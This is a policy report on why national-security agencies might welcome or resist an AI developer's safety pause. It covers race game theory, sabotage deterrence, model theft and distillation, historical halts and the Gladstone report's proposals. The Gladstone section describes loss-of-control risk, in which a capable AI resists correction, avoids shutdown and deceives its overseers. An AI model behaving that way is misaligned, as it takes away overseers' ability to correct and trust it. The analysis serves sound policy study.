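# National-security reasons for governments to welcome an AI safety pause

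## What a safety pause is and why a backlash is expected

In a safety pause, an AI developer temporarily stops training, testing or releasing its most capable models because of a safety concern. This section is about pauses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, and governments follow their work closely because a model that writes good software can also find weaknesses in other people's software. When one of these companies pauses, its government has to decide whether to punish it or welcome the pause.

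A common prediction is that if one developer pauses, the government will punish it by favouring its rivals. The opposing view is that some of the many people in any government whose job is to worry about attacks, theft and disasters may have their own reasons to want a particular pause.

### Four kinds of halt

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "pause" for four different events.

A developer's decision to halt training, the computation in which a model learns, counts as a safety pause if safety is the reason. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. This doesn't immediately take a product from anyone outside the company, but it delays the model. A developer's decision to withhold a finished model for safety reasons also counts. The company loses revenue at once, but the capability exists, and the company may still give a security agency access to it. For a government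 worried about its lead, a withheld model is a much smaller loss than one that nobody has trained.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, meaning one that involves several developers or several countries. He wrote that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, and he asked for common standards among democracies and negotiations with countries such as China, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In December, Amodei said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against the United States delaying alone, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between a supporter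 and an opponent, the supporter sketches how a mutual pause might work. The two countries would build the mechanisms in advance and agree on a red line that starts the pause. They would also set green lines, the kinds of control they would need to see before development resumed.

A legal ban binds everyone within reach of the law, whether or not they agree to it. Garekar lists a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, among the loose proposals in Congress, but the United States has no such law. In June 2026, however, the White House used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser,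 2026). That was a halt on security grounds, but the state ordered it, and it stopped the use of finished models rather than the training of new ones.

These differences limit what an official's view of one kind of pause can show about their view of another. The main premise of the backlash argument is that the rival keeps going. A coordinated slowdown removes that premise, so an official who favours one may still resent a company that stops alone. An official's opposition to a ban also shows little about how they would treat a company that stopped voluntarily.

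### The backlash argument, step by step

The argument can hold even if every official takes the danger seriously.

The expected backlash begins with the belief that a lead in AI is a form of military power. The clearest official statement of that belief is from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as systems that match or beat human capabilities across all cognitive domains. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal in Martina and Tong's *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style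 AI Initiative* (2024), saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg is now Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, and he signed *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), an essay against countries building their own AI from scratch, in that role.

The commission kept to the premise in its next annual report, writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By 2026 its practical advice had shifted somewhat. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, highlights AI proposals for security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive American uses and tighter conditions on chip exports. But the U.S.-China Commission's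 *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) still frames AI as a rivalry, with a whole chapter on China's bid to control the technology from chips to finished models. President Trump put the premise more bluntly in September, when he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins," as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026) describes support from both parties at a congressional hearing for keeping the American lead.

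Another claim is that the US lead over China in AI is thin. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", put it at six to nine months in June 2026 and said that overregulation could lose it, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If he is right, a six-month halt across the American industry would use up between two-thirds and all of the lead, while the loss from a two-week halt at one company looks small. How much a pause cedes therefore depends on its length and on how many developers join it, and people who warn of a backlash often specify neither.

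Developers themselves argue that rivals would fill the gap left by a pause. In a 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its earlier policy, the company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

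Foreign rivals may fill the gap too. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can copy the model. The committee found that these models were already in wide use across the American economy and that no American open-weight alternative could compete at the price and performance buyers want. It compared this to the way small rural carriers kept buying Huawei and ZTE network equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because the equipment was cheap and it worked. This is good evidence that customers do not wait for a domestic supplier, but weaker evidence about pauses, since the gap the committee describes is one of price and openness and was not caused by an American halt. The committee also attributes much of China's apparent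 progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. To the extent that this is true, an American halt would leave them with less to copy.

A government that wants the best available model will buy it from a developer that is still releasing models. Its support could include what the commission proposed in 2024, which was multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before all others. A developer that has just stopped work is a poor candidate for either. Suspicion about its motives would hurt its chances further. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies asking for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer competitors. An official who sees safety warnings as a commercial manoeuvre will probably see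 a pause the same way. The developer then loses both money and influence, and its competitors learn not to pause.

It is well documented that powerful people believe the early steps of this argument, but the final step, in which the government moves contracts and favour away from the company that paused, is inferred from those beliefs. The argument also has an internal tension. If American competitors quickly fill the gap the company leaves, the national lead hardly shrinks and the government has little reason to punish the company. If they cannot fill it, the government depends on the company and has no better supplier to turn to. A defender of the argument can reply that the government need not be angry, because a ministry that needs a working product will switch to the second-best supplier and may never switch back. That is a fair reply, but it describes ordinary purchasing rather than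 a backlash, and a short pause might not trigger a switch.

### Which part of the government?

So far this report has treated "the government" as a single actor with a single aim. In practice, several officials with different jobs would have to deal with a pause at once.

| Body | Its job | A likely first question about a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Buys AI models and uses them in military work | Does this delay something we have ordered? |
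| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gets into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones | Can the model find flaws that we could use, or flaws in our own systems? |
| Department of Homeland Security | Helps to defend civilian agencies and infrastructure such as power and water | How long do we have to patch? |
| Biodefence offices in several departments | Prepare for outbreaks and biological attacks | Could a non-expert make a pathogen with this? |
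| Counter-intelligence, led at home by the FBI | Catches foreign spies, including those who steal technology | Who can reach the weights? |
| Commerce Department | Promotes industry and controls exports; its testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models | Can our testers see the model and repeat the result? |
| White House | Sets policy and carries the blame when things go wrong | Does this help China? |
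| Congress | Writes laws and budgets and holds hearings | Why did we learn of this from the company? |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is more important than its size suggests, because a pause depends on a technical claim that someone in government has to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, suggests that CAISI should lead or be responsible for much of the work on model security, access controls and incident reporting.

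How each body interprets a pause will depend on the triggering finding, the test result or incident that the developer gives as its reason for stopping. Some findings concern misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. The relevant measure for these is uplift, which is how much ability to do harm a person gains from the model compared with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a library or search engine already offers gives no uplift. Other findings concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily reverse. An agency makes a threat reading if it judges that a finding reveals a danger to the country and that a pause would reduce it. It makes a lost-advantage reading if it judges that the pause mainly gives up capability or lead to an adversary. The NSA could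 plausibly make both readings at once, because a model that is very good at breaking into networks would help with one half of its mission and threaten the other.

Two officials in the same agency, with the same mission, could read the same test report and disagree solely because they view AI differently. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI, often unstated, that shape how policymakers rank its risks. Those who think AI is mostly hype would regard warnings about AI-driven cyber attacks as exaggerated. Those who see it as a normal technology would expect defenders to catch up over a couple of decades, and those who expect superintelligence would want drastic regulation soon.

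The White House has sent mixed signals. In September 2026 Trump said that his administration would do nothing to stifle AI progress, but he also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to incidents of AI getting out of control, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, told ABC News that Congress should act so that the country could slow AI development.

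### What would count against the backlash argument

Since so many statements about AI risk are in circulation, it helps to rank them by how much they bear on a developer's pause. From weakest to strongest:

1. General worry. Vance said the administration was "concerned" about AI in the same remarks in which he mentioned the Trojan horse. Concern of this kind is compatible with any policy.
2. A specific danger that a security body names as a threat to the country, such as uplift for biological weapons. This makes a threat reading possible, but the same body may prefer to meet the danger with better defences.
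3. Support for oversight, testing or regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he would welcome federal safety requirements for frontier AI. Such rules can exist precisely so that development continues, and support for them is not support for a pause.
4. Permission to stop. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in September that companies which believe their technology is unsafe can simply stop, with no need for anyone to force them, as 凤凰网 reported. Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".
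5. A halt that the government itself imposes for security reasons, as in June 2026. It shows that officials will sometimes give up the use of a leading model for a while. It does not show that they would thank a company for doing so unasked.
6. Support for an actual pause by a developer. Words count here, but conduct counts for more: an agency that asks a company to stop, or one that keeps its contracts with a company that has stopped.

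The fourth rung, permission, is easy to overrate. Kratsios and Sacks were arguing against regulation, and telling companies to stop by themselves suited that argument. Sacks said in a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", so he may let a company pause and still think the pause is a mistake. Permission rules out the crudest version of the backlash argument, in which the state retaliates against anyone who slows down. It doesn't rule out the version about purchasing, because an agency can respect a company's decision to pause and still buy from its competitor.

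The weight of a statement also depends on who makes it. Praise for caution is stronger evidence from a serving official with a budget, who has to answer for the delay, than from a former official, who risks nothing by it. The best evidence for the backlash argument would be a record showing that an agency moved a contract to a competitor because of the pause.

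## Why a security agency could gain from a halt

An agency that doesn't care about AI safety in general could still want a particular pause if it judged that removing the danger would help the country more than the lost time would hurt it.

### A rule for gains and losses

A simple rule captures that judgement. It is an illustration and not a formula that any agency uses. An agency gains from a pause if

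d × H > k × t × v

Here d is how much the pause lowers the probability of some harm, and H is the size of that harm. For the downside of the pause, t is the number of months lost, v is the value of a month's lead, and k is the share of the loss that rivals exploit.

Setting v = 1 measures everything in months of lead. If H = 100, the harm is as bad as losing 100 months of lead, a little over eight years. If rivals exploit half of a three-month pause (t = 3, k = 0.5), the agency loses 1.5 months. If the pause lowers the probability of the harm by 2 percentage points (d = 2 points), the agency gains 2 months, which is more than it loses. But if a rival soon creates the same hazard, the pause mostly postpones the harm, d falls to perhaps 0.5 points, and the agency gives up 1.5 months to gain 0.5. The agency breaks even when d is 1.5 points. For a two-week halt, it breaks even at only about 0.25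 points, although two weeks may not be long enough to fix anything.

Each agency would put different values into the rule. A biodefence office doesn't use the lead, so its v is close to zero and almost any fall in the chance of an outbreak is worth having. The Defense Department's v is high. Much of the disagreement inside a government could come from this difference in v, even among officials who accept the same test result.

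The quantities also depend on each other, which is awkward for supporters of pauses. If another American company quickly fills the gap, the country loses little from a pause, but that company has probably recreated the hazard too, so k and d are both small. Software flaws are a partial exception. If defenders use the three months to patch their systems, a rival model that arrives later has fewer flaws to find, so some of the benefit lasts.

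A fair comparison is between a pause and the next best measure, rather than doing nothing. If better defences or restricted access would remove most of the danger, a halt adds little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put avoiding strategic disaster first but don't propose restricting the pace of AI. They would instead make the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. So a security planner can think the danger is enormous and still see no need for a pause.

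### Races in which the winner may lose control

Loss of control over AI differs from most military dangers because it also threatens the country that is ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why that matters.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing scores higher whether the other country holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Only the order of the numbers matters.

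Now suppose that whoever races may lose control of what it builds, and that the expected damage to each country is 2. Subtracting 2 from every outcome in which anyone races gives this table, with the home country's payoff first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Home country races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the rival holds back, the home country now does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2). If the rival races, the home country still does better by racing (0 rather than −2). That leaves two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both racing, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

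Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. Their payoffs differ but fall in the same order: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The game changes only if the damage reaches the country that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise their table to account for the risks, but they lower only the payoff of a mutual race, from 2 to 1, so racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. Their case relies on other arguments, including the claim that a country's own choice affects whether its rival races.

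Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption, held by people who want to race to superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. The advantage would also require capabilities to leap ahead too fast for any rival to keep up, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people at home the means to overpower the rest of the government. These are all security problems in the ordinary sense, and an official could take them seriously without putting humanity above the nation.

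Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state goes ahead anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance that their own project ends in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. They expect a Chinese project to end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and they rate those outcomes as equally bad. A state that cares only about survival will then build superintelligence. Restraint is the better choice only if the estimate for China drops below 10%, so the decision depends heavily on whether the US can verify that China is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible, because a project of this size would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

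Other models make restraint look less likely. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that two countries will tend to accelerate as long as the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the severity of the catastrophe, the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. A trust dilemma is one of four results. In another, both countries pause because catastrophe looks so severe. In a third, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. When the countries are nearly level, both usually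 race, because a little corner-cutting could decide the outcome. If the American lead is as thin as David Sacks says, this last result makes restraint less likely.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't restrain a race that is already under way. If both countries suffer the same ruin whoever causes it, the ruin cancels out of the comparison between deploying now and waiting. The right-hand column of the table shows the same effect. Against a racing rival, the home country loses 2 whether it races or not, and if the damage were 50 instead, racing would still be better by the same margin. In the gain-and-loss rule, d is zero, so H doesn't matter. Tan also expects that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race.

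His conclusion holds only if the winner takes nearly everything and joining the race does not add to the danger. If two racing countries are more likely to cause a disaster than one, the country that joins brings extra damage on itself. In the table, extra damage of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races.

Tan's model also assumes that a race is already under way, which is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep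 insisting that it already is.

The players in all of these models are countries. If one American company stops and its competitors carry on, the United States has not held back, and Beijing has little reason to respond. The table is therefore much better evidence about a coordinated slowdown than about one developer's pause. A single company can, however, contribute information. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the damage they perceive, and a finding about loss of control that triggers a pause might convince officials that the expected damage is 2, when they had assumed it was close to zero.

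### The threat of sabotage

A sprint could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As Wildeford describes the idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, countries will be motivated to sabotage any rival project that threatens to reach superintelligence first, and this will create stability like that of nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. If this is right, a reckless American project makes American data centres targets, which gives a security agency a reason to prefer a slower one.

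Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also explain why officials might refuse to slow down. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Such officials would see a pause purely as a lost advantage, even though they fully accepted the danger.

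Critics doubt that the sabotage would happen or work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they allow for exceptions, such as visible signs that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires countries to observe each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

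The difficulty of observing AI progress also weakens the argument for a pause. If Beijing can't tell how close an American laboratory is to superintelligence, it will also struggle to tell whether the laboratory has stopped. And if only one of several American developers has stopped, the others remain targets for sabotage. Fear of sabotage therefore gives an agency some reason to want a verified national slowdown, but very little reason to welcome one company's halt.

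### Leads that leak

The argument about theft and copying applies more directly to a single company. A month's lead is worth less if an adversary can steal what the company develops. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and they think rivals could also steal a superintelligence project's research and model weights.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described a five-level security scale whose highest level means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at about level two or three in 2025 and doubted that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to level four or five.

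An adversary can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford demonstration that reproduced much of a stronger model's ability to follow instructions for about $600, though that figure excludes what Meta had paid to train the model the Stanford team started from. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of distilling its Claude model by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with it (Goldstein, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*). Elbaum regards distillation as a major reason why the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

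Leaks lower v in the gain-and-loss rule. The three-month pause that failed the test because it lowered the probability of harm by only 0.5 points would pass if v were below one-third. For that to happen, more than two-thirds of the value of each month's lead would have to leak away, so theft alone will rarely justify a pause that does little to reduce the danger. Theft matters more in close cases.

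If a pause is triggered by a finding that a model gives strong uplift for attacks, theft of the weights would give an adversary that uplift without any of the developer's safeguards. An agency might therefore want the developer to wait until it can protect the weights. A counter-intelligence official could reach that view without any interest in loss of control.

How much a halt protects depends on what the developer halts. Withholding a finished model from the public stops outsiders from distilling it, but a spy can still steal the weights. Halting training leaves no new model to steal, but it also leaves the developer's own country without one. Both kinds of copying have limits, since a thief does not necessarily gain the skill to build the model's successor, and a distilled model can remain weaker than the original.

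Elbaum draws the opposite lesson from leaks. He wants the Pentagon to station liaisons inside AI companies and, when the liaisons spot a breakthrough, to arrange a period of exclusive access before the public release. The Pentagon would then quickly turn the new model into military tools to use its head start before it disappears. The delay is meant to gain a military advantage and the work continues, so his proposal is not a safety pause. But it shows that the Pentagon could benefit from a delayed release if it kept access to the model.

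Learning that a lead is leaking could make an official either more or less willing to accept a halt. Leaks make the lead less valuable, so the official may decide that a halt would give up little. But leaks also bring the two countries closer to parity, where Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest, so the official may instead decide that the country must hurry.

### Nixon and biological weapons

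The United States has sometimes given up dangerous work for security reasons. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ended an offensive programme that dated from the Second World War and ordered the disposal of existing stocks. One reason he gave publicly was that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of the US decision to renounce biological weapons, describes several motives. Officials doubted that germs added much to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons, and they worried that American research was showing weaker states a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The White House was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. A country that is far ahead in expensive weapons has little to gain from inventing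 a cheap one, because its rivals can copy it and catch up.

Nixon's advisers' worry about weaker states applies well to AI. An official who believes a frontier model would help a small group carry out a devastating attack can reason, as they did, that the country already has better ways to fight and that the new capability mainly helps people who don't. The comparison is closest for findings about misuse, especially biological misuse.

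The rest of the case is a poor parallel for frontier AI. Nixon lost little by giving up biological weapons because he kept the nuclear deterrent, so v was close to zero. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could tolerate the deception partly because its defence had never depended on matching the Soviet programme. Frontier AI has no substitute comparable to the nuclear deterrent. Elbaum describes the Pentagon's most advanced systems as tethered to the models of a few companies.

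Nixon was also permanently closing a government programme on the advice of his own officials, and he didn't have to decide whether to believe a private company's account of its own test results. He didn't stop all of the work, since National Security Decision Memorandum 35, issued on the same day, still allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. An agency that welcomed an AI pause would probably want a similar exception, so that its own experts could keep studying the model while nobody else had access to it.

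### Halts on risky pathogen research

Pathogen research offers closer comparisons, because the halts were meant to be temporary. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for "gain-of-function" studies that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals through the air. The government also asked researchers to pause such work voluntarily, whether or not they received federal money. It allowed exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new process for reviewing such experiments.

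The appeal to researchers without federal money is the part that most resembles support for a private pause, because Washington asked people it did not fund to stop temporarily on safety grounds. It used the time to write rules. In an earlier case, the scientists themselves started the pause. Leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt in January 2012 to experiments on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, and they extended it to about a year while governments worked out how to oversee the research. This voluntary halt gave American officials time they wanted, which they used to draw up new conditions for funding.

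President Donald Trump, who is openly committed to winning the AI race, ordered the second government halt in May 2025. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his officials had written a stricter policy. It also ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, including China and Iran. The order lists widespread deaths and damage to national security among the possible effects of unrestricted research. Trump also promises in it to maintain American leadership in biotechnology, so he evidently thought a country could lead a field while stopping its most dangerous experiments.

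This offers an AI developer only limited reassurance. In these cases, as in 1969, the government gave up little of value, since few officials think a month's lead in making viruses more transmissible is worth much. Many of the same officials think a month's lead in AI is worth a great deal. Virologists could also stop a narrow class of experiments and carry on with the rest of their field. The dangerous part of AI is harder to separate, because the general ability that makes a frontier model dangerous is often what makes it useful.

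The government also had different means of control. It could stop most of the pathogen work by withholding grants. For research without federal money, Trump's order told officials to devise a strategy and to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority. Frontier AI developers depend mainly on private capital, and the White House had to use export controls to impose its June 2026 halt. In 2014 and 2025, the government chose to halt the research and set the terms. A company that pauses on its own makes that choice for officials and then has to persuade them that the danger is real.

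## The Gladstone report and what it asked government to do

Officials have sometimes sought evidence of AI's dangers themselves. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a study of the risks from advanced AI. The bureau deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract.

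Gladstone AI delivered its report to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) told the department that AI posed "urgent and growing risks to national security" and that the government had to intervene. Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who had run an AI start-up, and Mark Beall had worked at the Defense Department. The brothers first worried about AI in 2019, with OpenAI's GPT-2. They told VentureBeat that they became seriously concerned in 2020, when GPT-3 convinced them that larger models would keep becoming more capable.

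Gladstone's team spent thirteen months on the study and spoke to more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, AI companies, cloud providers and research groups. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that they had sought out sceptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers. They also held workshops where weapons experts from across the US government tried to find fault with their analysis and recommendations.

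### Two dangers and a race

The first danger is weaponization, which is close to what this report calls misuse. Someone could use a model to design or carry out a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack. No model could do all of this in early 2024, but the Gladstone report expected later ones to come closer. Instead of building such a model, an attacker could steal one from an American developer or download one whose weights were public. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model is cheap, and a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

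The second danger is loss of control. Developers can't reliably give a model exactly the goals they intend. The argument is that a very capable system will find effective strategies for whatever goals it ends up with, and for most goals these include gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, since a system that is off can't achieve anything. If its goals differ from what its developers intended, it may therefore resist correction and deceive the people in charge of it.

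This second argument rested on weaker evidence. Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* quotes Gladstone's admission that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI system would behave dangerously. Gladstone added that there was no evidence it would behave safely either, and relied on theory and on experiments with less capable systems.

The Gladstone report argues that competition makes both dangers worse. The first company to reach AGI could expect most of the profits, so each company has a reason to spend on capabilities before safety and security. The report therefore calls for rules that bind every developer.

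### Five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. The first is a set of interim measures for one to three years. An AI Observatory would track the most advanced work, a task force would oversee temporary safety rules for developers, and the government would tighten its control over the supply of AI chips. These measures would give the government time to prepare for the later steps.

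The second part would prepare the government for emergencies by training officials, agreeing on warning signs and writing contingency plans. In the third, the government would fund research on AI safety and develop standards. In the fourth, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to license the training and release of advanced models. Congress would also make developers liable for harm and define emergency powers. The fifth would extend the rules abroad through international law, an agency to verify compliance and joint controls on the supply chain.

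The most contentious proposals concern computing power. A regulator can measure the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed critique, *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), describes the report's example of a tiered system, in which stricter rules begin at 10²³ operations and tighten at 10²⁴. Above 10²⁵, nobody may train a model for now, because the risk of losing control is too high.

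GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the estimate Mowshowitz uses, twice the upper limit. TIME described the example differently, as a limit that could sit just above GPT-4. That would keep the frontier where it was, while the lower limit would move it backwards. Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were illustrations of how to calculate consistent thresholds and that the regulator would choose the real ones. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway.

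### Breakout timelines

The Gladstone report uses "breakout timelines" to reason about where such limits should go. A breakout timeline is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model that equals the current best. Arms-control experts use the same term for the time a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb.

A simplified version of the calculation is

T = C / (N × s)

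where T is the breakout time, C is the number of operations that training requires, N is the number of chips the actor has and s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose that C is 2.1 × 10²⁵, as for GPT-4, and that s is 4 × 10¹⁴, a plausible figure for a leading chip of the time. An actor with about 1,100 chips would then need 18 months. With 11,000 chips, it would need less than two.

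The Gladstone report gives an example target of keeping hostile actors eighteen months away from a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Under its plan, regulators would set the actual target according to how much warning contingency planners need. If preparing hospitals or power companies for a new kind of attack takes eighteen months, the limits should keep hostile actors at least that far from the capability. An official who cares only about defence could accept this reasoning without any view on superintelligence.

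Such a limit can also fail. If better algorithms cut C by a factor of ten, about 110 chips are enough for the same 18 months. The Gladstone report therefore suggested that the new agency might explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it conceded that this could hurt American industry and might not be feasible. The calculation also assumes training from scratch, so it doesn't cover an actor that steals the weights and has no need to train a model.

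### What would slow or stop development

Only some of the proposals would hold up the development of new models.

| Proposal | Effect on development |
|---|---|
| Ban on training above an upper computing limit | Stops the largest new models until the agency raises the limit |
| Licences for models above a lower limit | Slows training and release, and allows the agency to refuse either |
| Emergency powers | Can suspend one company's licence or, at the extreme, halt work across the industry |
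| Voluntary limits, if binding rules prove impossible | Developers hold back at the government's request |
| Limits on publishing efficiency research | Slows progress across the field |
| Controls on chip exports | Mainly slows foreign developers |
| Ban on publishing the weights of powerful models | Restricts release but lets training continue |
| Observatory, training for officials, safety research and contingency plans | No direct effect |

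The upper limit comes closest to a general pause. The agency could raise it once developers had shown that existing models were safe, and could lower it if those models proved to have dangerous capabilities. It would therefore be a halt with conditions for resuming, although the state would impose it. The emergency powers would also let the government order halts, and Mowshowitz notes that companies could sue for their losses if the government could not later justify the order.

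The voluntary fallback is the only proposal that resembles a safety pause, since developers would make the decision themselves. They also would not have to fear a backlash, because the government would have asked them to stop. Mowshowitz wrote that the major companies would not agree to a voluntary pause at 10²⁶ operations "without much stronger evidence that one is needed".

Gladstone didn't present its plan as a pause. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the question was how to introduce sensible safeguards, not "how do we stop AI development", and he told VentureBeat that a full stop on AI progress was unrealistic. Most of the plan is oversight and preparation, which an official could support while opposing any halt. But the plan also includes a ban on training models above a set size, which is a halt for the companies at the frontier.

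### How much weight the report can bear

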